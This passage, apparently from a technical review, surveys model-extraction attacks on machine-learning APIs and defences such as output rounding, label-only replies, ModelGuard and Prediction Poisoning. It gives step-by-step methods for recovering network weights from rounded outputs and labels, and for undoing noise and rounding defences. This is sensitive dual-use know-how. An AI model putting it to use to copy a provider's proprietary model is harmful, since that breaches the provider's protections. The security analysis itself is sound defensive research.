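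Copying text models took even fewer queries. Krishna and colleagues attacked a question-answering model that returned only a phrase from the passage it was given, so there were no confidence scores to hide. They sent it 87,599 queries, each a passage and a question made of randomly chosen words. The copy trained on the answers scored 79.1 on real questions, where 100 is a perfect match with the reference answers, compared with 90.6 for the target. Ten times as many queries raised the copy's score to 85.8. The attackers had no real passages or questions from the task, but they started from BERT, which had already learned a great deal about language from ordinary text, an advantage that an image attacker starting from an untrained network lacks.

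### Copies that have to match closely

Most of these tests measured accuracy, but an attacker who wants to fool the target needs fidelity. Such an attacker usually makes adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly so that a model misclassifies them. The attacker makes them on the copy, where calculations require no queries to the target, and hopes that they work on the target too.

Scores helped more with fooling the target than with matching its ordinary predictions. Juuti and colleagues measured how often an altered image designed on the copy made the target choose a particular wrong class. With 50 real images per class, the rate for digits was 16% with labels and 20% with scores. For traffic signs it was 25% and 35%. When any wrong digit counted, the rate was 48% with labels and 65% with scores. The two kinds of copy agreed with the target almost equally often on ordinary images,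 but they evidently behaved differently on images close to those. Withholding scores may therefore protect a fraud or malware detector more than the accuracy figures suggest. However, scores added little for traffic signs when any wrong class counted, because copies trained on labels already fooled the target at least 91% of the time.

Training on labels also reduced the BERT copies' fidelity slightly more than their accuracy. Agreement with the target fell from 94.9% to 94.2% on film reviews and from 82.2% to 80.9% on MNLI. It rose by half a percentage point on BoolQ, which is another reason not to rely on the BoolQ result.

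Even with full outputs, training rarely produces an exact copy. Jagielski and colleagues argued, from analysis and experiments, that inherent limits prevent any attack based on learning from extracting a truly high-fidelity model. Krishna and colleagues trained five target models for question answering on identical data with identical settings, changing only the random seed. The models' answers matched each other with a score of 90.4 on real test questions, 53.0 on the nonsensical questions about Wikipedia passages, and 41.2 on random words. Since a provider can't reproduce its own model's answers to such inputs by retraining it, an attacker training a copy can hardly expect to, however many decimals the API returns.

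## From fixed rounding to computed distortion, and the cost to honest users (2018 to 2026)

Because rounding to two decimals barely harms neural-network substitutes, some researchers looked for a stronger distortion. From 2018, they tried output perturbation, in which the provider computes a change to each reply that will mislead anyone who trains on it. These changes can be far larger than a rounding error, so the researchers also had to decide how much distortion an honest customer should accept.

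### Three early designs

In *Defending Against Machine Learning Model Stealing Attacks Using Deceptive Perturbations*, Lee, Edwards and colleagues (2018) subtracted an S-shaped function from each score and rescaled the results to sum to 1. Some different scores produce the same output, so an attacker can't simply reverse the formula. On CIFAR-10, after 19,200 queries, the attacker's substitute model agreed with the target on 40% of images, compared with 82% without the defence. The defence was meant to keep the top label, but the protected service agreed with the original model on only 85% of images, though its accuracy fell less, from 75% to 73%.

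Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz, who also wrote *Knockoff Nets*, proposed a defence in *Prediction Poisoning* (2020) that targets the substitute's training. Training on each reply shifts the substitute's weights in some direction, which the provider can estimate with a stand-in network. The defence searches for false scores that would shift the weights in as different a direction as possible. According to *Defending Against Model Stealing Attacks with Adaptive Misinformation* (2019), the API then returns a weighted average of the true and false scores, and giving the false scores more weight increases protection but reduces accuracy.

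Orekondy and colleagues reported that this multiplied the attacker's error rate by up to 85. Because an error rate can't exceed 100%, the substitute trained on undefended outputs must have been wrong about 1% of the time or less in that case, which suggests an easy task. *How to Steer Your Adversary* (2022) replaced the heuristic search with a provably optimal algorithm for a closely related objective.

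Distorted scores don't hinder an attacker who reads only the labels. To address this, *BDPL* (Zheng, Ye and colleagues, 2019) makes the labels of two-class models unreliable near the decision boundary. For each query, the service moves one feature at a time up and down by a fixed distance and checks whether the label changes. If it does, the service picks the reply at random, returning the true label only 53.5% of the time at the main setting.

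Against a line-search attack, the defence lowered the substitute model's agreement with the target on inputs near the boundary by up to 12 percentage points. In three of four tests, it left more than 80% of the returned labels unchanged. The check requires up to 218 extra predictions for an input with 109 features.

### Averaging away the noise

An attacker can reduce random noise by repeating a query and averaging the replies, if the provider draws new noise each time. Suppose the provider adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 to a score of 0.8731. A single reply reveals little about the third decimal, but the average of $m$ replies has a standard error of $0.05/\sqrt{m}$, which is 0.005 after 100 replies and 0.0005 after 10,000. If the noise is biased, the average converges to the biased score, and the attacker has only a fixed distortion left to undo. *ModelGuard* (Tang, Dai and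 colleagues, 2024) left random defences out of its analysis for this reason.

Adding noise before rounding can leave the provider worse off than rounding alone. With two decimals and no noise, 0.8731 always comes back as 0.87. If the provider first adds noise spread evenly between −0.005 and 0.005, the reply is 0.87 about 69% of the time and 0.88 about 31%, and the average is 0.8731. Averaging the replies to about 85 repeated queries brings the standard error down to 0.0005.

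Zheng and colleagues stored each randomised label and returned it whenever the same input arrived again, so an attacker could not average out the noise by repeating a query. An attacker can get round this by sending slightly different inputs. Zheng and colleagues claimed that their guarantee holds however many queries the attacker sends, but the guarantee's definition compares only two replies at a time. If each reply near the boundary is correct 53.5% of the time, a majority vote over 800 neighbouring inputs on the same side would be correct about 98% of the time.

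The same idea works on images. *Neural Honeytrace* (2025) describes a smoothing attack, which averages the outputs for several altered versions of each image. Kariyappa and colleagues had used a similar attack against their own routed networks.

### ModelGuard and the attacker who estimates the clean scores

Averaging repeated replies does not remove a fixed distortion, but an attacker who knows the rule may be able to use the replies to estimate the clean scores, the ones the model computed before the defence changed them. The attacker then trains the substitute on these estimates. Tang and colleagues designed ModelGuard to resist such an attacker, who they assumed could make unlimited queries.

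Let $y$ be the clean scores for one input and $\hat{y}$ the scores that the API returns. ModelGuard imposes three conditions:

- The total change, $\sum_k |\hat{y}_k - y_k|$, must not exceed a limit $D$.
- The class with the highest score must stay the same.
- The returned scores must be non-negative and sum to 1, so the total change can never exceed 2.

For the five-class cat photograph used earlier, rounding to one decimal changes the output by a total of 0.117, and returning only the label changes it by 0.633.

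The first version, ModelGuard-W, assumes that the attacker treats the scores as accurate. It shifts probability towards the classes with the lowest clean scores. With $D = 0.6$ it can shift 0.3, and for this picture it moves all of that from "cat" (0.6834) to "ship" (0.0036). The reply becomes "cat" 0.3834, "ship" 0.3036 and "dog" 0.2579, and a substitute trained on many such replies will learn to give pictures of cats a high score for "ship".

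An attacker who knows the rule can generate many plausible sets of clean scores, apply the defence to each, and keep those whose distorted versions match the reply. The attacker then averages the matching sets to estimate the clean scores. In theory, this estimate minimises squared error because it is the mean of the clean scores given the reply, $\mathbb{E}[y \mid \hat{y}]$.

Tang and colleagues called this the Bayes attack and ran a partial version with a million candidate sets. They generated the candidates around the true clean scores but didn't tell the attacker which set belonged to which query. A real attacker couldn't generate candidates this way, so the test favoured the attacker in this respect.

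### Grouping the scores

ModelGuard-S, the second version, returns the same reply for many different sets of clean scores. Even a perfect estimate can then only be the average of the group. The service keeps a list of representative score sets for each label and handles a query as follows:

1. Compute the clean scores and find the top label.
2. Go through that label's representatives, starting with the oldest.
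3. Return the first one whose total distance from the clean scores is at most $D$.
4. If none is close enough, add the clean scores to the list as a new representative and return them.

This is a form of rounding in which the permitted values depend on the scores that customers' queries have produced so far. Returning the oldest matching representative keeps the replies consistent. If the API returned the nearest one instead, the reply to a given input would change whenever a closer representative joined the list, and an attacker could infer from the change that the clean scores lie near the border between two groups. Tang and colleagues tested a nearest-first rule by sending the same 50,000 queries twice to a classifier of 256 kinds of object. The reply changed for 2,335 queries, and averaging the two replies reduced the attacker's mean estimation error on those queries from 0.300 to 0.193.

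Step 4 reveals some exact scores. If the attacker were the only customer, any reply that hadn't appeared before would be a new representative, and so a set of exact scores. A handful of these isn't enough to reconstruct an image classifier, but it could help someone solve for the weights of a small model.

### What the lower bound guarantees

Tang and colleagues proved that however the attacker estimates the clean scores, the expected squared error has a minimum that rises with the uncertainty left after seeing the replies. For $N$ queries and $C$ classes,

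$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \tilde{Y} - Y \rVert^2 \;\ge\; \frac{NC}{2\pi e}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{2}{NC}\,h(Y \mid \hat{Y})\right)$$

Here $Y$ denotes all the clean scores, $\hat{Y}$ the replies and $\tilde{Y}$ the attacker's estimates. The conditional entropy $h(Y \mid \hat{Y})$ measures how spread out the possible clean scores are once the replies are known. For a single score that could lie anywhere within a rounding step of width $s$, the entropy is $\ln s$ and the bound gives a typical error of at least $0.24s$. With one-decimal rounding that is 0.024, close to the 0.029 that the best estimate achieves.

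The proof doesn't assume that the answers are independent, because $h$ is the joint uncertainty about all of them. The bound therefore still holds for an attacker who knows the model family, but it may guarantee nothing. The loan classifier has 41 unknowns, which determine every clean score once the attacker has chosen the inputs. With more than 41 answers, the possible sets of scores lie on a 41-dimensional surface in a higher-dimensional space. The entropy $h$ is then minus infinity, which makes the bound zero.

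The correct lower bound on the error in that case is zero, because an attacker who searches for rounding edges can estimate the weights, and hence the clean scores, as precisely as they like. Calculating the uncertainty of each answer separately and adding the results would wrongly give a lower bound of 0.024 per score.

The formula as written has a similar problem, because scores that sum to 1 leave only $C-1$ free values per query. Counting only the free values fixes this. A deep network may have more parameters than the attacker has scores, so the bound need not fall to zero. But the answers still depend on shared weights, so their joint uncertainty is smaller than the sum of their separate uncertainties.

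Tang and colleagues assumed that the attacker knows the target's architecture, and they gave the substitute the same one. But their Bayes attack estimates the clean scores one reply at a time and uses the architecture only afterwards, when the substitute trains on the estimates. A stronger attack might use the connections between replies to improve the estimates.

### The comparison with rounding and labels

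They compared the defences on four image classifiers. The main attacker sent 50,000 images from other public collections. They set the limit on total change at 1.0 for the defences that allowed such a limit. The table gives the substitute's accuracy. The first column of figures is for an attacker who trains on the returned scores as they stand, and the other columns are for whichever attack worked best.

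| What the API returns | 200 birds, scores as returned | 200 birds, best attack | 256 objects, best attack | CIFAR-100, best attack | CIFAR-10, best attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full scores | 71.28% | 71.28% | 83.00% | 65.96% | 87.86% |
| One decimal | 63.27% | 66.33% | 81.76% | 64.83% | 87.37% |
| Lee and colleagues' distortion | 57.71% | 71.35% | 82.81% | 65.44% | 86.58% |
| Prediction Poisoning | 49.90% | 71.16% | 82.80% | 65.25% | 87.20% |
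| ModelGuard-W | 32.14% | 67.69% | 80.83% | 62.54% | 85.63% |
| ModelGuard-S | 52.97% | 55.56% | 75.17% | 59.74% | 85.36% |
| Label only | 49.10% | 53.33% | 75.81% | 61.19% | 86.16% |

On the bird data set, the two earlier defences provide essentially no protection once the attacker estimates the clean scores, although they look effective before that. Rounding to one decimal did better than either of them on three of the four data sets. Rounding discards information, while an attacker can sometimes reverse a computed distortion even when it is large.

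ModelGuard-S discards more of the information in the scores than rounding to one decimal does. On bird images, the copy's highest agreement with the target model was 79.67% with full scores, 72.52% with scores rounded to one decimal, 59.27% with ModelGuard-S and 57.59% with labels only. On CIFAR-10, no defence made much difference, because with ten classes the labels alone are enough to train a good copy.

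One-decimal rounding and ModelGuard-S had the same largest total change to any reply, 1.00, on every data set except CIFAR-10. ModelGuard-S therefore appears to give much more protection for the same maximum change. The comparison doesn't include the average change, so a typical customer may still lose more precision under ModelGuard-S than under rounding.

### Why labels set the limit

In the table, models protected by ModelGuard-S were harder to copy on three of the four data sets than models whose API returned only labels. The best possible attack would do at least as well against ModelGuard-S as against a label-only API, because every ModelGuard-S reply contains the correct top label and an attacker can ignore the rest.

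The discrepancy comes from how Tang and colleagues ran the smoothing attack. Against label-only access, the attack averaged the labels of three altered versions of each image, and it was the best attack on all four data sets. Against ModelGuard-S, it averaged the returned scores, which worked less well on the objects (74.05% instead of 75.81%). An attacker could have kept only the labels and reached 75.81% there too. An attacker can therefore do at least as well against ModelGuard-S as the label-only row shows. The advantage of ModelGuard-S over label-only access is that honest customers still receive approximate scores.

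The same limit applies to any defence that preserves the top label. Lee and colleagues acknowledged this in 2018 and aimed only to make the scores useless, so that the attacker would have to rely on labels. On CIFAR-10, an attacker using labels needed 19,200 queries to reach 78% agreement, compared with 4,800 using full scores.

*ADS-C* (Ullah and Khojasteh, 2026) adapts a method designed for language models. It uses a stand-in student model to work out which false scores would most harm a substitute, then increases the distortion up to a set maximum, stopping earlier if the top class would lose its lead. Substitutes trained on the distorted scores lost 17.4 percentage points of accuracy on CIFAR-100 and 29.6 on CIFAR-10, finishing 17.1 and 29.7 points below substitutes trained on labels alone. If these figures come from the same settings, an attacker who switched to labels would lose about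 0.3 points on CIFAR-100 and nothing on CIFAR-10.

The undefended scores already contained little information beyond the label. The attacker's images came from the same source as the training data, and for the median CIFAR-10 image, the target model assigned the wrong classes a combined probability of less than one in a million. Even rounding to five decimals would have left only the label for that image. Ullah and Khojasteh also state that no earlier perturbation defence guaranteed the top label for every query, but ModelGuard's second condition does.

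### What honest users lose

Ullah and Khojasteh suggest a test for defences that change labels. If the service loses as much accuracy as the substitute, the provider might as well deploy a worse model. The language-model method failed this test when they applied it to CIFAR-100 without protecting the top label. At one setting, the substitute lost 5.9 points and the service lost 12.2.

Other defences also make the model less accurate as the provider strengthens them. *Black-Box Dissector* (2021) reports results for a CIFAR-10 classifier that was 91.56% accurate without a defence. Adaptive misinformation, which deliberately gives wrong answers to queries that look unfamiliar, reduced this to 91.23%, 89.10% and 85.14% at successively stronger settings. Prediction Poisoning did not reduce accuracy at a mild setting, but lowered it by about two percentage points at a stronger one.

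Some defences also slow the service down. Tang and colleagues found that Prediction Poisoning and ModelGuard-W noticeably delayed replies, while ModelGuard-S added little delay. *DivQAT* (Khaled, Gohring de Magalhães and Nicolescu, 2025) considers such delays impractical for small devices and instead trains the distortion into the model. *Let Them Steal* (2026) concludes that the harm to ordinary users makes output perturbation hard to deploy wherever quality matters.

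A defence that preserves the label still makes the scores less useful to customers who rely on them. Customers commonly use scores to detect unfamiliar inputs, on the assumption that a classifier is less confident about a kind of image it has never seen. Tang and colleagues tested only this use of the scores. They measured how often a familiar image would get a higher top score than an unfamiliar one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. ModelGuard-S kept the result above 0.8 for limits up to 0.75, and in most cases above 0.7 for limits up to 1.5. Label-only access gives exactly 0.5, because every image gets the same score.

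Customers also use scores to choose which cases to decide automatically. Two decimals are enough for a lender that sends applications scoring between 0.60 and 0.95 to a loan officer. With one decimal, a reported score of 0.6 could be anything from 0.55 to 0.65, so the lender can't tell whether the application falls above or below the lower threshold.

ModelGuard-S at a limit of 1.0 would be useless to this lender. Any two approval scores between 0.5 and 1 differ by at most 0.5, so the total difference over the two classes is at most 1. Every approved applicant would therefore get the score of the first one approved. If that score were 0.8731, every approval would go to the loan officer. ADS-C can do similar damage, because it may reduce a confident prediction until the top class is only about 5% more likely than the runner-up.

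Calibration suffers for the same reason. In a well-calibrated model, for example, about 90% of the applicants who score 0.9 repay. Rounding to two decimals barely affects calibration in the middle of the range, but giving everyone in a large group the first applicant's score can make it much worse.

Improving calibration can also help the attacker. Neural networks tend to be overconfident, and a standard correction softens the scores by dividing the logits by a constant. When Ullah and Khojasteh softened the scores strongly, dividing the logits by 4, the substitute's accuracy rose by 4.7 points on CIFAR-100 because the softened scores contained more information about the wrong classes. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy fell by 1.0 point.

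### When two decimals hide a fourfold risk

Ordinary rounding does the most harm to API customers who predict rare events. Suppose an insurer's model gives one group of policyholders a 0.001 risk of a serious claim and another a 0.004 risk. With 10,000 people in each group, the insurer should expect 10 claims from the first and 40 from the second. Rounding to two decimals turns both risks into 0.00.

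The insurer can no longer rank the second group above the first, charge it more, or refer anyone with a risk above 0.003 for a closer look. The scores are also badly calibrated, since 0.25% of the people with a reported risk of zero will make a claim. A single claim from one of these people counts as an infinite error under the usual logarithmic measure of forecasting error.

A limit on total change doesn't prevent this problem. Replacing 0.004 with zero changes the two class scores by 0.008 in total, less than a hundredth of the limit in Tang and colleagues' comparison. They describe total change as a generic measure and say a provider may need a different one for a particular use.

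Rounding to three decimals would separate these two groups, but it would not separate risks of 0.0006 and 0.0014, which both become 0.001. A provider could instead round the logit, for example to the nearest 0.1. Risks of 0.001 and 0.004 have logits of −6.907 and −5.517, which round to −6.9 and −5.5. These convert back to risks of about 0.0010 and 0.0041.

If logits run from −10 to 10, this allows 201 possible replies, or at most 7.65 bits each, compared with 6.66 bits for two decimals. The error in an attacker's equation would be at most 0.05 at any score. That is larger than the 0.02 that two-decimal rounding gives at a score of 0.5, but much smaller than the error it gives near 0 or 1. The insurer could still tell the groups apart, but an attacker could still search for the points where the rounded value changes, as with any fixed rounding rule.

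## Exact recovery of neural networks from rounded outputs and from labels (2020 to 2026)

A trained substitute imitates the target model without recovering its weights. Since 2020, researchers in cryptography have tried to calculate those weights, much as a codebreaker works out a cipher's secret key from chosen messages. Rounding seems like a natural defence because the original attack relies on very small differences between outputs.

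### Reading weights from kinks

Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, attacked networks of ReLU neurons, which output zero unless the weighted sum of their inputs is positive. The network is a linear function of its input as long as no neuron switches on or off. If an attacker moves the input along a straight line, the output follows straight segments joined by kinks, and each kink shows where a neuron switched.

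The attack uses the network's raw output, the number that a service would normally convert into a probability. For a network with one hidden layer, it works as follows:

1. Pick a line through the input space and measure the output's slope at both ends. If the slopes differ, there is a kink in between, and repeated halving locates it.
2. At the kink, measure the slope along each input feature, once on either side. All the other neurons contribute equally to both measurements, so any change in slope comes from the neuron that switched.
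3. Each change equals the neuron's weight on that feature, multiplied by the weight that the network gives to the neuron's output. Dividing one change by another removes the second factor and leaves the ratio between two of the neuron's weights.
4. Work out the neuron's constant from the fact that its total is exactly zero at the kink.
5. Find out on which side the neuron is active, by changing the input so that only this neuron's total moves. On the inactive side, the output stays the same.

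Suppose one neuron in the loan classifier computes 2 × income − debts − 1, and the network multiplies the result by 0.5. The neuron switches when income and debts are both 1. At that point, the slope for income rises from 0.3 to 1.3 and the slope for debts falls from 0.1 to −0.4. These changes, 1.0 and −0.5, have the same ratio as the neuron's weights, 2 and −1.

Once the attacker has the hidden layer, they can find the output layer by solving a set of linear equations. In a deeper network, the attacker recovers the first layer, calculates its output for any input, and repeats the procedure on the next layer.

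Carlini and colleagues recovered a digit classifier with 100,480 parameters in under an hour, using about 3 million queries. The copy's output differed from the original's by at most about $4 \times 10^{-8}$ on any input in the range they considered. In general, the time their method needed for step 5 grew exponentially with the width of the layer. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2023) gave a polynomial-time method for this step that works when attackers see full outputs.

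### Why the attack needs so many digits

To estimate a slope, the attacker moves the input a distance $h$ and divides the change in output by $h$. The distance has to be short, or other neurons may switch along the way. If the API rounds outputs in steps of $s$, the difference between two outputs can be wrong by as much as $s$, and the slope by as much as $s/h$.

With $h$ at one millionth and outputs rounded to two decimals, the estimated slope is almost always zero. Even with nine decimals, it could be wrong by 0.001.

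Small errors grow from layer to layer. Carlini and colleagues found that an error of about $10^{-6}$ in the first layer became $10^{-4}$ in the second, which could prevent recovery of the third, so they added a step that refines each layer before attacking the next. They also assumed 64-bit arithmetic, which gives about 16 significant digits, and wrote that adding noise or returning only labels would "easily break" the attack.

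### Rounding the raw output

Noman and colleagues tested rounding against this attack in a course report at MIT. They used very small networks, with 221 to 3,281 parameters and a single output, and trained them only briefly on random data. At $N$ bits, the API rounds the raw output to the nearest multiple of $2^{1-N}$, so removing one bit doubles the rounding step.

The original attack succeeded in 8 of 9 runs at 64 bits and in none at 32, 16, 8 or 4 bits. Rounding to 32 bits changed the outputs by only about one part in $10^{10}$, which an honest customer would hardly notice. That change is still far larger than the noise in 64-bit arithmetic, which is about one part in $10^{16}$, although Noman and colleagues describe it as smaller.

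Rounding the network's weights instead of its outputs gave much less protection. The original attack remained nearly perfect with 16-bit weights and failed only at 8 bits. A network with rounded weights still has straight segments and sharp kinks, so the attacker can measure its slopes.

### Measuring slopes over long intervals

Noman and colleagues then designed an attack for rounded outputs. Instead of making the smallest possible change to the input, the attacker makes a large one and counts how many rounding levels the output crosses. With a rounding step of 0.01, an output of 0.87 is at level 87. For a point $x$, a direction $d$ and a distance $R$, the estimate is

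$$\text{slope} \approx \frac{\big(\text{level}(x + Rd) - \text{level}(x - Rd)\big)\, s}{2R}$$

Rounding shifts each output by at most half a level, so the difference between the outputs at the two ends of an interval is wrong by at most one level. If the outputs cross 64 levels over that interval, the estimated slope is wrong by at most 1/64, or about 1.6%.

Suppose the unrounded output at $x$ is 0.8731, the true slope is 0.3742, and the API rounds to two decimals. Moving 0.001 either way gives 0.87 both times, so the estimated slope is zero. Moving 1 either way gives unrounded outputs of 1.2473 and 0.4989, which the API returns as 1.25 and 0.50. These are 75 rounding steps apart, so the estimated slope is $75 \times 0.01 / 2 = 0.375$, an error of about 0.2%.

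The estimate is valid only if no neuron switches within the interval. To check this, the attacker also queries the midpoint and compares its level with the average of the two ends. Here the midpoint is at level 87 and the average is 87.5, so the attacker accepts the estimate. If a neuron had switched at $x$ and raised the slope to 0.9 beyond it, the upper end would have been at level 177 and the average would have been 113.5. That is too far from 87, so the attacker would have rejected the interval and tried a shorter one.

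The attack estimates the slope along every feature at a series of points on a line, then subtracts each set of slopes from the next. If exactly one neuron switches on or off between two points, the differences are proportional to that neuron's weights. The attack collects about 200 sets of differences, groups those that point in nearly the same direction, and takes the median of each group. It then works out on which side of each kink the neuron is active and fits the output layer to the rounded outputs.

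The table gives results for two networks, each trained from three random seeds. Noman and colleagues measured the change in output at 32, 16, 8 and 4 bits. The other figures in the change-in-output column are estimates, based on the error halving with each extra bit.

| Bits | Rounding step | Average change in output | Successes, 221 parameters | Successes, 841 parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.0000000005 | 1 part in 10 billion | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
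| 24 | 0.00000012 | 1 part in 50 million | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| 20 | 0.0000019 | 1 part in 3 million | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| 18 | 0.0000076 | 1 part in 800,000 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| 16 | 0.000031 | 1 part in 200,000 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| 14 | 0.00012 | 1 part in 50,000 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| 12 | 0.00049 | 1 part in 12,000 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| 10 | 0.0020 | 1 part in 3,000 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| 8 | 0.0078 | 1 part in 1,000 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
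| 4 | 0.125 | a few percent | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

A copy counts as a "success" here if its average error is less than half the average size of the output, so even a fairly rough copy qualifies. The best copies at 32 bits had errors of about 0.01%.

On the largest network, with 3,281 parameters, the attack used 7.7 million queries with outputs rounded to 32 bits, and the copy's error was 12%. Carlini and colleagues had recovered a network with 4,020 parameters from about 370,000 unrounded outputs, with an error of less than one trillionth. So even 32-bit rounding makes the copy much less precise and requires many more queries. With 7.7 million rounded answers, an attacker might get an equally good copy by training a substitute.

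### Where rounding becomes safe

According to the report's abstract, the provider is safe at 18 bits or fewer, but the body gives a limit of 16 bits. The table supports the lower limit, since the attack succeeded in five of six runs at 18 bits. The penalty quoted in the abstract, five parts in a million, is also the figure for 16 bits. Even at 16 bits, the attack succeeded in one of six runs.

In their discussion, Noman and colleagues say that neither attack succeeds at 8 bits, and they recommend that setting to providers who can tolerate an error of one part in a thousand. But their preliminary result for a deeper network, with two hidden layers of 15 neurons, contradicts the claim that 8 bits is enough to stop the attacks. The copy's error was 11.7% at 32 bits, 12.2% at 16 and 11.4% at 8, and the attack failed only at 4 bits.

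That result comes from one network trained from one seed, so it needs repeating. It is odd that the deeper network was easier to copy at 8 bits, and that the error barely changed as the rounding became coarser. Something other than rounding may have limited the accuracy of all three copies. But on the report's current evidence, a provider could not safely rely on any setting between 8 and 16 bits.

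Noman and colleagues attribute the failures at 16 bits to the size of the network's linear regions. The interval has to be long enough to cross many levels but short enough to stay within one region. They varied several of the attack's settings at 16 bits, but the error never fell below 60%, which they took as evidence of a real barrier.

A rough calculation makes that doubtful. At 16 bits, an output with a slope of 1 crosses 64 levels over an interval of 0.002, while each input feature typically varied by about 1. A network with 10 or 20 neurons seems unlikely to have such narrow regions, unless its slopes were far below 1. The limit may therefore come from this particular program.

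An attacker could also use a much shorter interval by locating two neighbouring rounding edges through repeated halving, as in the search on logistic models. The slope is then the rounding step divided by the distance between the edges. In the worked example, the two edges are less than 0.03 apart, whereas counting 75 levels took an interval of length 2.

### Following the boundary between labels

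Label-only access hides the kinks in the network's output, because the label usually stays the same when a neuron switches on or off. Chen, Dong and colleagues showed in *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2024) that an attacker can still recover the parameters of a two-class ReLU network. The copy's raw output matches the target's up to a positive constant factor, which the attacker can't determine from labels.

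They extracted networks with up to 100,000 parameters in a few hours on a single processor core. These networks had very few neurons, though, and most of the parameters were weights on the many inputs. The computation grows roughly as $n \cdot 2^{n^2+n+k}$ for $n$ neurons in $k$ hidden layers. With two hidden layers, that is about 17 million steps for four neurons and $5 \times 10^{34}$ for ten.

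Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues (2024), in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting*, found a way to avoid this exponential growth by studying the shape of the boundary between two labels. Within a linear region of the network, the boundary is flat. Where it crosses into a region with a different neuron switched on, it usually bends. The attack uses these bends in place of the kinks:

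1. Take two inputs with different labels and find the boundary between them by repeated halving.
2. Follow the boundary until it bends.
3. Measure how the boundary is tilted on each side of the bend, by searching for nearby boundary points along every input feature.
4. Collect many bends and work out which ones belong to the same neuron. Enough of them determine the neuron's weights, apart from scale and sign.
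5. Find out on which side of the bend the neuron is active, then move on to the next layer.

They reported extracting a CIFAR-10 image classifier with 935,370 parameters and 832 neurons. This is by far the largest network in the label-only experiments, but the attack did not use labels alone. Ito, Miura and Todo (2026) report in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* that the experiments on trained networks used the target's internals to carry out step 5. The program calculated the boundary's tilt from the actual weights and read directly from the network when a neuron had switched.

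A later version of the 2024 paper added a complete attack from labels, but on an artificial network with three hidden layers of 32 neurons. The network's weights and constants were chosen rather than trained, in a way that makes step 5 much easier.

An earlier paper, *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2025), shows that in deep networks a single neuron that is almost always active can stop the attack. The attacker needs to see the neuron switch between active and inactive, and the chance of observing this falls exponentially with depth. The paper proposes recovering such a neuron's weights indirectly, through the neurons in the next layer.

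### A complete attack from labels

In step 5 of the 2024 attack, the attacker walks along the boundary in both directions from a bend and checks which way a later neuron switches sooner. This is usually the active side, but not always, so the attacker has to repeat the walk at 100 to 1,000 bends for each neuron. With only labels available, each walk takes many queries, and small measurement errors can look like bends.

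Ito and colleagues replaced the walks with a calculation on bends that the attacker has already collected. The neuron's weights contribute to the boundary's tilt only on the active side of a bend, so across many bends the angle between the tilt and the weights varies more on that side.

On a digit classifier with five hidden layers of 128 neurons, the new method gave the correct side for 506 of 510 neurons, and the boundary walks gave it for 337. Both tests used 50 bends per neuron and exact measurements.

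They used this method to carry out what they believe is the first complete label-only attack on trained deep networks. The target networks had four or six hidden layers of 16 neurons each.

| Target's task | Hidden layers | Parameters | Queries | Agreement on random inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (MNIST) | 4 | 13,546 | 5.3 billion | 98.48% |
| Digits (MNIST) | 6 | 14,090 | 106 billion | 99.95% |
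| Clothing (FashionMNIST) | 4 | 13,546 | 5.3 billion | 100.00% |
| Clothing (FashionMNIST) | 6 | 14,090 | 106 billion | 99.74% |

At Google's 2016 minimum price, the queries would have cost about \$2.7 million for each of the smaller networks and \$53 million for each of the larger ones. The attacker used almost all of these queries to collect bends. Each bend took about 265,000 queries, because the attacker has to measure the tilt of the boundary along each of the 784 pixels on both sides of the bend.

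A ten-class label carries up to 3.3 bits, so by the counting argument, recovering 13,546 parameters at 20 bits each requires at least 82,000 queries. The attack on the smaller networks used about 65,000 times as many, so later attacks may need far fewer. Ito and colleagues say the main thing to improve is how the attack collects bends.

The agreement figures come from tests on random noise, not on images of digits or clothes. The attack recovered every neuron except those active on at most 1% of these noise inputs. Some of the missing neurons might be active more often on real images, in which case the copies could agree with their targets less often than the table suggests.

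### The distance to commercial models

In *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) break a defence that trains neurons to have similar weights. They also conclude from the attacks on rounded outputs and labels that limiting output precision alone does not generally prevent cryptanalytic extraction.

Returning only labels doesn't make extraction impossible, but it can greatly increase the number of queries needed. In 2020, Carlini and colleagues used about 30 queries per parameter with full outputs, while the label-only attack used about 390,000 per parameter on its smaller networks. The comparison is rough because the first network had one hidden layer and the others had four. Deeper networks also take more work to extract. Going from four hidden layers to six added 4% more parameters, but Ito and colleagues collected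 20 times as many bends.

The largest trained network they recovered from labels alone had 96 hidden neurons and 14,090 parameters. Commercial image classifiers commonly have millions of parameters, and large language models have billions. None of these experiments shows that exact recovery is practical at those sizes, with or without rounded outputs.

The attacks also assume conditions that a commercial API may not meet. Ito and colleagues' attacker knows the number of layers and neurons, although *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (2026) addresses that requirement. The attacker must also be able to submit any real number as an input, and the network must use high-precision arithmetic. An API that accepts ordinary image files typically allows only 256 values for each colour of a pixel, which is too coarse to locate a boundary to many digits.

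The target in all these experiments was a fully connected ReLU network. The 2023 polynomial-time attack also applies to convolutional networks, which are common in image recognition. It does not apply to networks with smooth activation functions, which many large language models use, because the outputs of these networks have no kinks. Wu and colleagues mention more recent studies of other activation functions, so this limitation may not last.

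## Language-model APIs: withholding token probabilities and reasoning (2023 to 2026)

The attacks on ReLU networks don't carry over to large language models, which accept text instead of real numbers. But in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered an entire layer from models that OpenAI was selling at the time. They used optional numbers that the API returned alongside the text, and a provider can withhold those numbers.

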